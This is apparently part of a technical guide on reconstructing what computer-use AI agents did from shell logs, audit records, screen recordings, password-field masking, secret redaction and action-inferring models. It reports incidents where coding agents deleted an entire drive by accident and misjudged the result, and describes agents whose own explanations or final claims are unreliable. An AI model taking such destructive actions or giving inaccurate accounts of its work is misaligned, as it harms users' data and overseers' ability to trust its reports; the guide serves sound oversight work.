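`script` also records an exit status, but in an ordinary session it is the shell's status when the session ends, so it doesn't show whether `rm` succeeded. asciinema has an option to shorten long pauses during playback, but the timestamps in the file keep the original timing, so a reviewer should use those to match a recording to screenshot times.

`pam_tty_audit` is a Linux module that logs what particular users type into a terminal. According to *pam_tty_audit(8)*, Linux doesn't log this input by default. The log contains keystrokes but no output, so it includes a press of Tab but not the name that Tab completed. A shell tool that runs commands without a terminal leaves no entry in the log. If the agent uses `ssh` to work on a second computer, the first computer still logs what the agent types, although the commands take effect on the second.

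`sudo` runs a command with different rights, usually an administrator's. By default, it logs both allowed and refused attempts, according to Arch Linux. It can also record a command's input and output, but according to Simplified Guide, an administrator has to turn this on, and a newer version, sudo-rs, doesn't support it. If the agent had used `sudo rm -f march.pdf`, the ordinary log would contain the user and the command line, while the output recording would be empty because `rm` printed nothing. The command's exit status could show whether it reported an error. *sudo_logsrv.proto(5)* includes a field for the exit status in the messages that sudo sends to a central log server.

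The Linux audit system works at a lower level and can record each program that starts and each file that changes, but an administrator has to write rules for it. Red Hat's *7.5. Defining Audit Rules* gives one that logs every start of a particular program. The records contain the arguments after the shell has replaced aliases, variables and wildcards. Training notes by bopann show a shell receiving a whole line of commands as a single argument. Shell tools often run commands this way, so a reviewer may find the model's original line in one record and the programs it started in the records that follow.

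In those records, `success=yes` means only that the program started. To find out whether it deleted a file, the reviewer needs a record of the deletion itself. *Audit log decode*, a message on a Red Hat mailing list, contains one for an attempt to delete the file `/var/log/secure`. It gives the current folder and the file's path, labeled `DELETE`, followed by `success=no exit=-13`, which means that the system denied permission. A reviewer who saw only the label could think that the file was gone. The number after `exit` is the result of one request the program made to the operating system, not the program's exit status. The command line in this record is in hexadecimal, where `rm` becomes `726D`, so a plain text search for "rm" wouldn't find it.

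A log of program starts also has gaps. The shell runs some commands, including `cd`, without starting a program. When a script deletes files through its own code, as the packaging script did, the log shows only that the script started. A rule that logs changes in the folder would record those deletions. If a person and an agent share an account, both kinds of record list the same user, and the reviewer has to tell the person's actions from the agent's by time or by the program that issued the command.

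### The records of a deleted drive

In June 2026, a Cursor user described the loss of about 200 GB of data in *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*. At the user's request, the agent had moved a project folder from the desktop to another drive. It then tried to remove the empty original with the Windows command `rmdir /s /q`, which deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. Windows misread the nested quotation marks around the path and applied the command to the whole C: drive.

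The user saved Cursor's data before reinstalling Windows and later used it to reconstruct the deletion. The stored command names only the desktop folder, and the agent described it as "Force remove empty Desktop folder via cmd", so a reviewer who read only those two entries would conclude that the agent had removed one empty folder. But the command's output contained about 95 kilobytes of "access denied" messages for files elsewhere on the drive. `rmdir` printed a line for each file it couldn't delete and nothing for those it deleted, so the output was mostly a list of surviving files.

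Cursor also keeps a table of files its agent deletes, but this deletion isn't in it. The table records only deletions made with the agent's separate file-deletion tool inside Git repositories, which are folders under version control. Cursor's staff confirmed the gap and wrote that they already knew about the problem with quotation marks.

The saved data also included the agent's reasoning, in which it acknowledged deleting the root of the C: drive by mistake. An agent's own account isn't always this useful. In another thread, *Source file deletion*, Cursor's staff called a model's explanation of a deletion "just its own guess" and planned to check the model's shell tool requests instead.

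A second user reported a similar accident in July 2026, in *[Windows] Agent Shell*. The agent was trying to delete a temporary folder. The shell tool's record contained the command, the current folder, the start and end times and an exit status of 32. Because the status was above zero and the temporary folder still existed, the agent concluded that the cleanup had failed. But Windows's journal of file changes contained about 210,000 deletions in roughly 40 seconds.

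Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that gives the agent a list of changed files after each command and holds the changes back until the user accepts them. They tested it on 11 tasks in which a command had a hidden, destructive side effect. With the list, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the work, but the user could still reject them.

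## Passwords and other masked text

A command typed in a terminal is readable on screen even if it prints nothing, but password fields and prompts hide the typed text. Suppose an agent has to download an invoice from a supplier's portal, where its company has a `clerk` account that can view invoices and an `admin` account that can also place orders. The agent clicks into the username field, types `clerk`, presses Tab, types a password and presses Enter. A frame captured just before Enter shows the username and twelve dots in place of the password.

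### How each surface hides the text

A browser masks typed text when a page's designer marks the input as a password field. According to MDN's *&lt;input type="password"&gt; HTML attribute value*, a reference page for web developers, the browser usually replaces each character with an asterisk or a dot, and some browsers let the user switch to plain text. Designers can also use password fields for other sensitive text, such as the US Social Security number in one of MDN's examples. A standard field is about 20 characters wide but accepts longer text, so a screen capture may not show every dot of a long password.

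Masking changes only what the browser draws. The field still contains the real text, and a script on the page can read it while someone is typing. The script in MDN's Social Security example reads the number this way and shows it unmasked on a line below the field.

Some browsers show each character of a password for a moment before hiding it, which is mainly useful on phones, where it is hard to type a password correctly. If an agent operates a phone one key at a time, a screen recording could capture the whole password. A single screenshot would show at most the last character typed.

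Most terminal programs hide a password by turning off echo, the display of typed characters. Echo stays off until the user presses Enter, according to *sudoers(5)*, the manual page for sudo's settings, so a frame of the prompt looks the same whether the agent has typed the whole password or nothing. In Ubuntu 26.04, however, sudo prints an asterisk for each character, partly to help users notice typing errors, as Ubuntu's *Sudo-rs enables pwfeedback by default for Resolute Raccoon* explains. Pressing Tab at the prompt hides the asterisks (OMG! Ubuntu, 2026), so a Tab in the key log at that point probably isn't part of the password.

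A password can still end up on a terminal screen. sudo normally doesn't prompt for one if it can't turn off echo, but an administrator can override this with the `visiblepw` setting. sudo also doesn't prompt again for a while after a user enters the password. If an agent sends a sudo command and the password in one batch during that time, the password may go to the shell, which displays it and tries to run it as a command.

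The accessibility tree usually includes a password field's label, type and focus state, but has dots or an empty value in place of the text. This varies between browsers and operating systems, so testing with a made-up password is worthwhile. A harness that instead reads the field through a script in the page gets the real text.

### Recordings that hide more than the screen did

Some recording systems also cover fields that were readable on the screen. Anchor Browser, a company that hosts browsers for agents, offers a setting, off by default, that blurs passwords, email addresses and credit card numbers in recordings and live views. The setting may hide the username as well as the password dots, because many sites use an email address as the username.

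Session-replay tools, which show website owners how visitors use their pages, store the contents of a page and each change to it, then rebuild the page for playback. Many developers use the open-source library rrweb, which can block or ignore chosen elements and mask inputs by type. Pulsegate, a small analytics project, masks only password fields in its recordings, so email addresses, phone numbers and ordinary text remain readable. According to its planning notes, rrweb can mask inputs only while it is recording. Masking therefore can't be added to an old recording or removed to reveal the original text.

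Defaults vary between products. A developer of the monitoring tool Sentry wrote, in a discussion opened by bruno-garcia (2024), that it forces the masking of password inputs in rrweb itself, even for customers who have unmasked other text. PostHog's *Privacy controls* describes masking every input by default in the visitor's browser, so the text never reaches PostHog. Datadog has a mode that replaces each input with three asterisks, regardless of length. In that mode, both `clerk` and the twelve-character password would appear as `***`, so the reviewer couldn't see which account the agent tried to open.

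Hosted agent browsers also record sessions. Browserbase's *Session recording (rrweb)* says the company records every session automatically and is phasing out rrweb replay but keeping video recordings. A video shows the fields as the browser drew them, so the username is usually readable and the password appears as one dot per character.

### What the frames leave open

Suppose the passwords for `clerk` and `admin` both have twelve characters. The agent could have typed any of these:

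| What the agent typed | Dots | What the site shows next |
|---|---|---|
| The password for `clerk` | 12 | The list of invoices |
| The password for `admin` | 12 | "Wrong username or password" |
| The password for `clerk`, with one wrong letter | 12 | "Wrong username or password" |
| An old password for `clerk` | 9 | "Wrong username or password" |

If the invoices appear, the agent almost certainly typed the right password, unless the two accounts share a password or the browser was already signed in. If the login fails, the twelve dots rule out the old password, but the agent could have typed the `admin` password or made a typing error. It could also have typed the password for an unrelated service and so sent it to the supplier's site.

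Knowing the length of a long random password barely helps someone guess it. Ubuntu's developers calculate that there are about 4.4 × 10³¹ possible passwords of exactly 16 characters, and that all the shorter ones together come to only about 1% of that number. The length is more useful to a reviewer who has a list of the passwords the agent had access to, because they can rule out every one of a different length.

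Screen captures often don't show even the dots that mask a password. If the agent sends the username, password and Enter in one batch, the first frame afterwards shows either the page after login, such as a list of invoices, or an error message. Some sites also ask for the username on one page and the password on the next, so a frame of the second page may not show which account the agent was trying to open.

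### The password in the log

The records that compensate for missing frames are also the most likely to expose the password. When the model enters a password with an ordinary `type` action, the requested action contains it in clear text. The sample handler in Anthropic's documentation returns `typed:` followed by the text, so the acknowledgement contains it too. Anthropic's sample logging function saves both and would therefore store the password twice. The sample agent loop also sends the conversation back to the model on every turn, so the password leaves the developer's environment each time until it is removed. A log of input events would store the password as individual key presses, which are easy to reassemble.

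A demonstration by Sudo (2022), the project that maintains the original sudo, shows how much the two kinds of record can differ. A user turned on the recording of input and output and changed the password of an account named `bla`. In the replay, the terminal shows "New password:" with nothing after it, just as it did live. The separate input file contains this:

```
passwd bla^Mblabla^Mblabla^M^D
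```

`^M` stands for Enter, so the new password was `blabla`, typed twice.

### Redaction

Since version 1.9.10, sudo can write asterisks to the input file in place of passwords, but an administrator has to turn this on with the setting `!log_passwords`. Sudo looks for a password prompt in the terminal's output, then replaces the input with asterisks until the user presses Enter or the terminal prints a character (Miller, 2022, *sudo changeset 13754:5fa969cfdef4*). The log still shows that someone typed a password and how long it was.

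sudo's redaction rule fails if a program prints an asterisk for each character, because the first asterisk ends the redaction. For example, if an agent in a recorded session connects to an Ubuntu 26.04 computer with `ssh` and uses sudo there, the new asterisks at the remote prompt could leave most of the password readable in the first computer's log. sudo also doesn't redact passwords typed at prompts it doesn't recognise, although an administrator can add patterns for them.

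Browser Use, an open-source library for browser agents, redacts by value instead. The developer registers each secret under a name, and the library replaces it with a marker such as `<secret:password>` in the results and messages it returns. It also catches common encodings of the secret, including base64, hexadecimal and reversed text. It doesn't redact screenshots, live views or files that the model's own code writes.

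Redaction by value misses a password typed with one wrong letter, because the text no longer matches the registered secret. Nearly the whole password then stays in the log, which is bad for secrecy but would let the reviewer see why the login failed. Redacting everything typed into password fields would hide both the password and the typing error.

### Placeholders

With placeholders, the model never receives the password. The model outputs the secret's name, and the harness then substitutes the value. In the current version of Browser Use, the model calls `type_secret('password')`. If the developer has tied the secret to a domain, the library first checks the address of the page or embedded frame that will receive the keystrokes, and types nothing if it can't determine the address.

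A log of requested actions then contains the name of the secret, which is usually more useful to a reviewer than the characters, but the log doesn't show whether the substitution worked. *fix: add variable substitution to keys tool* (trillville, 2026) corrected a bug in Stagehand, another library for browser agents. One of Stagehand's two typing tools replaced placeholders such as `%password%` with the secret, while the other, the keys tool, typed the placeholder itself. An agent could easily trigger the bug by clearing a field with Ctrl+A and Delete and then using the same tool to enter the password.

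The corrected tool returns the original placeholder to the model to keep the secret out of the conversation, so the log looks the same whether the tool typed the secret or `%password%`. In the portal example, a frame might show which one it typed, because the masked field would hold ten characters for `%password%` and twelve for the real password. Reading the field back may not help if the harness redacts the answer, because a placeholder in the answer could be either the field's actual text or what the harness substituted for the real password.

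When a Browser Use secret has a name ending in `bu_2fa_code`, the library uses it to calculate the current six-digit login code and types that. Two identical placeholders in the log can therefore stand for different codes, and the reviewer needs the time of each entry to work out which code was valid.

A password that appears in a readable field still reaches the model through the screenshot. For an earlier version of the library, Browser Use recommended turning off the model's vision to prevent this. A developer who did this without a separate recorder could have no frames of the session.

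### Autofill by a password manager

A password manager can fill in the login so that the agent doesn't have to type it, as 1Password does for Claude. The agent requests a login, the user approves it in 1Password's desktop app, and the agent stops reading the page while 1Password fills in and submits the form. If the submission fails, 1Password clears the fields before the agent continues. The agent receives only the login's title, username and saved websites, and a success or failure status.

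This creates a deliberate gap in the agent's record. The log goes from a request to a status, and the agent's screenshots don't show the filled form. 1Password checks that the form was submitted, but the site could still have rejected the password, so the reviewer needs the next frame to see whether the agent is signed in.

1Password records some of the information missing from screen captures. It keeps each approval in the item's usage history, and it fills a login only on websites saved with that login. An approval lasts until the agent's session ends, with the credentials held for at most nine hours, so one entry doesn't show how many times 1Password filled the form.

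Hosted browsers offer similar services. Steel's *Secure Browser Auth for AI Agents* describes filling and submitting stored credentials within about two seconds, with an option to blur the fields. Steel's *Keep Login Secrets Out of Browser-Agent Prompts* recommends recording which task requested a credential but not the request body. It also warns that blurring protects only the filled values, and that the pages after login may be just as sensitive.

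### Handing control to a person

A person can also take over at the login page. Cloudflare's *Human in the Loop* describes a workflow in which someone opens the live browser session, enters the credentials and returns control to the script. The model never receives the password, but its log also omits anything else the person might do between the last frame before the handover and the first one after it, such as changing a setting or opening a different account. The harness should at least record who took over and when control changed hands.

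When a person takes over from the agent to type a password, other programs on the machine don't stop recording. If one of them logs key presses, it stores that password just as it would one typed by the agent, and a reviewer without the handover times could attribute those keys to the agent.

Some developers turn off recording for sensitive work. Browserbase lets developers do this when they create a session, and they can still watch the session live. The setting applies to the whole session, so Browserbase also keeps no record of what the agent did after the login.

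### Vendors' rules on typed secrets

OpenAI tells developers that typing sensitive data into a form already counts as transmitting it. A script on the page can read a field before anyone submits the form. OpenAI's definition of sensitive data includes passwords, one-time codes, API keys, contact information and precise location. The agent should ask for confirmation immediately before typing such data, unless the user has already approved that specific use. The user can approve a login in the first prompt, but has to take over for the final step of changing a password.

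Nous Research takes a stricter approach with its Hermes Agent harness, whose system prompt forbids the model from typing passwords. The documentation recommends using the operating system's autofill instead. On the harness's hosted desktop, users can also take over to log in and enter two-factor codes. The harness's typing tool blocks certain dangerous text, such as `sudo rm -rf /`, but the password rule is only an instruction to the model, so it doesn't guarantee that the logs are free of passwords.

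Anthropic advises developers to avoid giving the model access to login details. If a task requires a login, Anthropic tells them on the same page to put the username and password in the prompt between tags such as `<robot_credentials>`. The saved conversation then contains the password before the agent presses a key. Anthropic also warns that when Claude works in a tab through its browser extension, screenshots make anything visible there part of the conversation, and it recommends against using the extension on sensitive sites.

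If an agent follows OpenAI's rule, the records should also contain an approval in the first prompt or a confirmation just before the typing. If they contain neither, the agent may have broken the rule, or the developer may not have saved the confirmation.

### A log entry without the password

A harness for the portal example could store an entry like this:

```
time:        2026-12-03 14:03:22
task:        download invoice 1182
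credential:  portal/clerk, version 7
site:        https://portal.example.com
field:       password input, label "Password"
delivery:    sent, no error
result:      signed in, page shows account "clerk"
```

If the harness is reliable, the entry shows that the harness took the `clerk` credential from storage, sent it to the password field on the supplier's site and then found the agent signed in as `clerk`. The account name on the page is the strongest evidence, because it comes from the site and not from the labels on the stored passwords. A frame of that page would let the reviewer check the name.

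If someone later changes the password, a reviewer who looks up `portal/clerk` without the version number may find a value that the agent never used. But neither the name nor the version proves which password was stored there, because someone could have saved the `admin` password as `portal/clerk` by mistake.

If the result were "wrong username or password", the entry wouldn't show whether the cause was an outdated password, that kind of labelling mistake, text left in the field from an earlier attempt, or something else. It also can't show what the site's scripts did with the password, or whether the model learned it some other way. In Browser Use, for instance, code that the model writes can read the stored secrets.

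A harness could help with the failed login by adding to the log a keyed fingerprint, a short code calculated from the typed text and a secret key stored elsewhere. Someone with the key and access to the stored passwords could calculate the codes for the `clerk` and `admin` passwords and see which one matches the code in the log. If the fingerprint didn't use a key, anyone who obtained the log could try likely passwords until one matched.

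## How much can be recovered from the images alone

A reviewer may have only a screen recording of a session and no log. Much of the evidence on what such images reveal comes from researchers who want to train agents on tutorial videos from the internet. The videos don't list the keys people pressed, so the researchers train another model, called an inverse dynamics model, to infer the action between two frames or the actions within a stretch of video.

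Researchers test such a model by running it on recordings for which they also have the real input, then comparing its predictions with that input. The models do well on clicks and typed text but poorly on other key presses.

### Naming the action between two screenshots

In *Watch and Learn*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) trained an inverse dynamics model to identify an action from a pair of screenshots, one taken before the action and one after. They collected about 600,000 pairs with a program that opened web pages and carried out known actions, such as clicking, scrolling or typing a common English word. The model chooses one of six actions: click, release the mouse button, move the mouse, scroll, type or wait. It also predicts the position of a click and the text of any typing.

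On 100 test pairs for each action, the model got 95% of the clicks and 86% of the typing right, including the click position or typed text. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model without this training, got 68% and 77%.

The test excluded the cases that are hardest for a reviewer. The researchers removed every pair of screenshots in which fewer than 50 of the more than 900,000 pixels changed, except for waits. The removed pairs looked almost identical, as screenshots do before and after a hidden change.

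The model also can't output a keyboard shortcut, because none of its six actions is one. If someone presses Ctrl+C between two identical frames, the closest available label is "wait". If someone sends an email with Ctrl+Enter, the model may predict a click that never happened. Song and colleagues explain that their web data rarely captures shortcuts, so the model has no visual context to learn them from.

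They argue that this limitation has little effect because most shortcuts have an equivalent menu item or toolbar button, so the model can still cover nearly all real tasks. The conference version, *Watch and Learn* (2026), states the same limitation and makes the same argument.

The reply is reasonable if the goal is to train agents, because an agent that has learned to click Send can send email without knowing the shortcut. Song and colleagues also found that training the open model Qwen 2.5-VL 7B on 53,125 of the videos raised its success rate on OSWorld-Verified, a widely used set of desktop tasks, from 1.9% to 13.0%.

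But a reviewer needs to know what the agent did in a particular session. In the email example, the compose window closes whether the agent clicks Send or Discard, so replacing the unknown shortcut with an unknown click leaves the reviewer with the same two possibilities.

Labeling a shortcut as a menu click can also contradict the rest of the recording, because a continuous recording would normally show the menu open. The blind and low-vision people in *A11y-CUA Dataset* pressed an average of 179 keys per task and never used the mouse. A model limited to mouse actions and typing could only describe their shortcuts as actions they didn't take.

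### Finding key presses in video

*VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) included key presses and worked from video instead of pairs of screenshots. A detector first lists each action's type with its start and end times, for example typing from 3.5 to 5.5 seconds. A second model then uses each segment to fill in the details, such as the coordinates of a click or the text typed. The researchers trained the detector on 154 hours of screen video from the OpenCUA project, recorded together with the real mouse and keyboard input.

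They tested the detector on another 23 hours of recordings:

| Action | Number in the recordings | Share the detector found | Share of its detections that were right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scroll | 1,691 | 80% | 93% | 0.86 |
| Click | 14,247 | 76% | 88% | 0.82 |
| Typing | 2,040 | 64% | 89% | 0.75 |
| Drag | 1,462 | 52% | 78% | 0.62 |
| Key press | 842 | 8% | 40% | 0.14 |
| All actions | 20,282 | 70% | 88% | 0.78 |

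F1 combines precision and recall into a single score between 0 and 1, which is low if either is low. The score for key presses is very low because the detector found only about 70 of the 842. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the subtle visual evidence that such actions leave.

A reviewer can't tell which keys the person pressed, even from those 70. The researchers counted a detection as correct if the type of action matched and the times overlapped at all. The results also don't separate shortcuts from single keys.

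The second stage is meant to identify the key. The researchers checked 500 of its answers on YouTube tutorials and accepted 67% of the typing answers but only 36% of the key-press answers. They had no record of the real input for these videos, so they accepted an answer if the action would plausibly have produced the change on screen. By that standard, both Ctrl+Enter and Ctrl+Shift+D would be acceptable answers when a Gmail compose window closes, although the first sends the email and the second discards it.

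### Rare keys and overall scores

The detector's overall F1 of 0.78 doesn't reflect how badly it did on key presses, because they made up only 4% of the actions. Missing all 842 key presses would have lowered the share of actions it found by less than half a percentage point.

*Pixels to Keys* (Pillai, Prashnani and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in a racing game, Trackmania, so its figures don't carry over to office software. Its models predict from short clips which of five keys the player is pressing. Four keys drive the car, and the fifth, Space, returns it to the starting point, which players rarely need to do. One model had an overall accuracy of 0.887 but an F1 of only 0.256 for Space.

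Accuracy can be this misleading because it also counts every key that the model correctly marks as not pressed. Suppose a player presses Space in 10 out of 1,000 frames. A model that never reports Space is right about it in 99% of frames but misses every press. In an agent's session, Ctrl+Enter might be one keystroke among hundreds of typed characters, but it sends the email. A reviewer relying on such a model therefore needs its score on the particular kind of key as well as its overall score.

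Some of the game's key presses had no immediate visible effect. For example, the best model missed a player braking while the car was in the air. The researchers also mention keys that change something the player can't see yet, such as adding an item to an inventory. The models received quarter-second clips, which usually end before such a change has any visible consequence.

The models may also have been guessing from players' habits. The best one scored about 0.87 on the steering keys, while a model trained to play the game, which predicts the next key without seeing its result, typically scores about 0.8. Pillai and colleagues suggest that their model may partly have learned what players usually do, though they say this needs further testing. With office software, a model like that might report Ctrl+Enter whenever a compose window closes, because people who finish writing an email usually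 send it. It would then be wrong in unusual sessions, which are often the ones someone needs to review.

Keyboard input is also harder to recover in unfamiliar software. The open-world-agents model *Generalist-IDM-1B* was trained on 267 hours of video and input from 29 PC games. Pillai and colleagues report that its keyboard accuracy on two games it hadn't seen was 63% and 28%.

### Recent models on office software

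For office work, the most useful test is more recent. Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026), in *Desktop-Delta Bench*, gave eight models pairs of frames from people working in Linux applications, one from just before an action and one from just after it. The models weren't told what the person was trying to do. They had to name the type of action and its details, including the exact text or key combination. The table shows each model's better result from two settings:

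| Model | Typed text exactly right | Key or shortcut exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 81.5% | 46.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.3% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.4% | 38.4% |
| MiniMax M3 | 56.3% | 19.6% |
| GLM-4.6V | 45.2% | 12.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.6% | 10.7% |
| Holo 3.1 | 38.5% | 5.4% |

The best model on *Desktop-Delta Bench* identified 52 of the 112 keys and shortcuts. This is much better than VideoAgentTrek's result suggests, although the two tests aren't directly comparable. In *Desktop-Delta Bench*, the model is told that an action took place and only has to identify it, whereas VideoAgentTrek's detector also has to find the action in a long video.

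The pairs in *Desktop-Delta Bench* were also easier than those in a typical session. The researchers started with 2,732 pairs and kept 1,550, removing those that didn't clearly show a single action. This should have removed most of the hidden and ambiguous changes, and the best model still got more than half of the remaining keys and shortcuts wrong. On all the key presses in the original recordings, it would probably have done worse. (The researchers don't report how many of the removed pairs were key presses.)

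Newer models may get better at detecting small visible changes, such as an asterisk that disappears from a title bar. But if two keys produce identical frames, a better model can only make a better guess about which one the person pressed.

Typed text is easier to recover because it usually stays on the screen, where a model can read it. *EvoGUI* (2026), a similar test with web pages, warns that scores for typed values partly measure the ability to read text. This hardly matters to a reviewer when the text is visible, but it means the scores don't apply to masked fields. *Desktop-Delta Bench* doesn't measure masked fields either, because the researchers excluded or covered any login details in the frames they released.

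Even with visible text, 84.4% is too low for some purposes. If an agent typed a bank account number, a reviewer would need every digit to be right, so reading the number directly from a sharp frame would be safer than relying on a model's transcription.

### Longer recordings

A longer recording can reveal a hidden change if something later in the session depends on it. Standard Intelligence, a company that trains computer-use agents on video, uses this to label actions with its inverse dynamics model. The company's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* explains that the model can label Cmd+C, the Mac shortcut for copying, only when the pasted text appears later. The model therefore processes the whole stretch of video before it labels any action, and labels the actions it is most confident about first.

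Suppose an agent edits a document and later closes it without the application asking about unsaved changes. If the application normally asks, a reviewer has good evidence that the agent or the application saved the document in between. But this doesn't show when the save happened, or whether the agent pressed Ctrl+S or used a menu between frames.

Some hidden changes never have a visible effect. If an agent copies a customer's address and then copies something else before pasting, the address won't appear in what it pastes. So a reviewer can't conclude from the recording that the agent never copied the address.

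Standard Intelligence trained its labelling model on 40,000 hours of screen recordings with known actions, compared with the 154 hours used to train VideoAgentTrek's detector. The company is confident the model can label almost any video accurately, but it doesn't report accuracy for individual keys. In its own tests, typing improved more slowly in agents trained on the model's labels than in agents trained on recordings of the real input. The company thinks errors in the labels caused this.

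*Inverse Dynamics Model for Action-Annotating Screencasts*, from p(doom), describes a smaller, publicly available model that takes in ten screenshots covering about two seconds and lists the actions, including shortcuts such as Cmd+S. Its F1 was 0.86 on 44 short, hand-checked Mac recordings, but p(doom) doesn't give separate scores for key presses. It warns that actions without visual evidence "can be missed or hallucinated", and that the model can confuse Cmd with Ctrl.

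The model's output gives a frame number, an action type and a key for each action, so it looks much like an input-event log. A developer who saves this output with a session's records should label it as inferred from images. Otherwise, a later reader could mistake an invented Cmd+S for one the agent pressed.

### Automated judges with and without action records

Developers often use a model to judge whether an agent completed its task, based on the instruction and some record of the session. If that record contains only screenshots, the judge has the same difficulty with hidden and ambiguous changes as a human reviewer. Several studies compare judges that receive different records, but none was designed to test keyboard actions.

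*GSAR* (2026) makes the most direct comparison, testing a judge of phone agents with and without the history of the agent's actions. The judge did noticeably worse without the history, and the paper explains that it can then miss critical intermediate steps in some tasks. Phone agents mostly tap and swipe, though, so the result may not hold for keystrokes on a desktop.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes two judges for web tasks, only one of which receives the agent's full action history. That judge, WebJudge, agreed with people's verdicts 85.7% of the time, while the judge from the WebVoyager project agreed 78.7% of the time. But the history may not explain the gap, because WebJudge also selects the most relevant screenshots and ignores the agent's final answer, which may be false.

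Rosset and colleagues' own judge, the Universal Verifier, uses both kinds of record. It scores the session once without the screenshots and once with them, to detect claims the images don't support. When the two conflict, it gives the screenshots more weight than the agent's claims. This works well if an agent reports placing an order while the screen shows an error message, but it doesn't help if the agent reports saving a file and the screen looks the same whether or not the file was saved.

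Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, tested what a judge gains from inspecting the computer itself. Their verifier can read files, databases and settings after the agent has finished, as well as look at the screen. They compared it with a judge that works only from the observations it is given, and with a script that another model writes to check the result of each task. All three used the same underlying model. The table shows how often each one accepted a run that had actually failed:

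| Judge | Phone tasks (AndroidWorld) | Desktop tasks (OSWorld) |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied observations only | 15.4% | 27.9% |
| Automatically written script | 16.9% | 25.9% |
| VeriCUA | 7.7% | 13.9% |

VeriCUA made about half as many of these errors as the judge limited to supplied observations. Some of the improvement came from caution, since VeriCUA reached no verdict in 22% of the desktop runs and the researchers counted each of those as a verdict of failure. It also recognised slightly fewer of the successful runs, 71.3% compared with 75.0% for the other judge.

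The script's results show that access to the computer isn't enough by itself. The script could also inspect files and settings, but it did only slightly better than the observation-only judge on desktop tasks and slightly worse on phone tasks. Sun and colleagues point out that an automatically written check may not test whether the task was completed. For example, a script that checks only whether a document exists will accept it even if the agent never saved its latest edits.

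None of these studies reports separate results for keyboard shortcuts, so they don't show how many wrong verdicts come from missing keystrokes. To measure that, researchers could give a judge the same sessions twice, once with the full action history and once with only the key presses removed.

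## What an input-event log adds to the images

If the harness kept an input-event log, a reviewer can read the agent's keystrokes instead of guessing them from the screen. Suppose the agent in the email example sent its click, text and Ctrl+Enter in one batch. The table shows the log beside the two frames around it, with the time at which the harness carried out each requested action or captured each frame:

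| Time | Log | Frame |
|---|---|---|
| 14:03:21.104 | | Frame 41: the colleague's email with an empty reply box |
| 14:03:21.310 | Click at (640, 420) | |
| 14:03:21.842 | Type "Approved" | |
| 14:03:22.015 | Press Ctrl+Enter | |
| 14:03:22.960 | | Frame 42: the inbox |

Frame 41 shows which email was open and that the point (640, 420) was inside the reply box. The log adds the text of the reply and the keys pressed after it. Frame 42 would look the same if the agent had pressed Ctrl+Shift+D, which discards the reply in Gmail, but the log shows that it didn't.

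A log also records the order of the inputs. If Ctrl+Enter had come before the typing, the agent could have sent an empty reply and then typed "Approved" into the inbox, where single letters can act as shortcuts. The log records the number of presses as well, which matters for keys such as Tab and Ctrl+Z.

A reviewer can use the logged times to work out what a frame should contain. The harness captured frame 42 about 0.9 seconds after Ctrl+Enter, and Gmail's "Message sent" notice normally stays up for at least five seconds, so the notice should be in frame 42. If it isn't, the reviewer has a reason to check the Sent folder. A complete log also shows whether the agent clicked Undo before the notice disappeared.

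T(s, k) is the state after the agent presses key k in state s, and the log records k. When the frames before and after are identical, the log still shows that there was a key press to investigate, although the key may have done nothing.

### Four places to record a keystroke

Software can record a keystroke in the model's response, in the harness, in the operating system, or in the page or application that receives it. Recorders in the operating system usually rely on a hook, a function that the system calls whenever a key goes down or up. For Ctrl+Enter, the four logs would differ:

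| Where | What the log holds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model's response | `ctrl+Return`, sometimes with a reason | Whether the harness ran it, keys the harness added, and anything a person typed |
| Harness | The command, its time, and any error or refusal | Keys from people or other programs, and the focused field unless the harness looks it up |
| Operating-system hook | Ctrl down, Enter down, Enter up, Ctrl up | The reason for the keystroke, and any input that bypasses the system's keyboard events |
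| Page or application | The key event and the field that received it | Keys that went to other programs or that the operating system handled first |

Cua, a company that makes software for running computer-use agents, keeps the model's records separate from the harness's. According to Cua's *Demonstrations, skills, and trajectories*, an agent trajectory contains a run's messages, model outputs and screenshots, while a recording made by cua-driver, the program that operates the desktop, contains the actions sent to the driver. An investigator would check the trajectory for why the agent pressed Ctrl+Enter and the driver recording for whether the harness sent the shortcut. The driver doesn't record calls that only read the screen, so a gap between two entries in its recording may be time the agent spent inspecting a window.

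A hook can miss text altogether. According to Cua's *All tools*, the driver's typing tool on macOS inserts text through the accessibility interface, which involves no key presses. A reviewer with only the hook's log would then see a click followed by Ctrl+Enter and could conclude that the agent sent an empty reply.

*A11y-CUA Dataset* combined a hook with a browser extension. The operating system exposed the browser's tabs and address bar but not changes inside a web page, so the extension recorded typed input, focus changes and page loads there. Either source can record key presses, so anyone counting them has to avoid counting the same keystroke twice.

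Some systems record the connection to a remote computer instead. Cua's recorder for VNC, a common remote-desktop protocol, saves the connection's screen updates and input events in one file. The file wouldn't include input events that reach the remote computer another way, such as from a harness running on it. Cloudflare's hosted browser service returns a separate list of events for each tab, so a reviewer has to merge the lists by time to follow an agent that switched tabs.

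### The fields of a useful entry

An entry for the Ctrl+Enter keystroke could look like this:

```
time:             14:03:22.015, 8.412 s after start
recorded by:      harness, as a requested action
action:           key
keys:             Ctrl+Enter, pressed once
delivery:         key events, window in foreground
target window:    "Re: Purchase" - browser, process 844
target field:     text box "Message Body"
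acknowledgement:  "OK", effect not checked
frame before:     0041
frame after:      0042
```

The `recorded by` line keeps readers from mistaking a requested event for a delivered one. The other fields can also mislead, depending on how the recorder fills them. *ShowUI-Aloha* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a recorder built for teaching agents from human demonstrations, and excerpts from the recorder's log show two of these problems.

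In one excerpt, a person searches for GitHub. The log lists the keys G, I, T, H, U and B, and the processing software turns them into the action "Type 'GITHUB'", but the frame shows "gi" in lowercase. The two differ because the recorder names keys by their capital letters whether or not the person holds Shift. Case doesn't matter in this search, but it would in a password or a Linux file name. A useful entry therefore contains the characters the keys produced, or every modifier key that was down.

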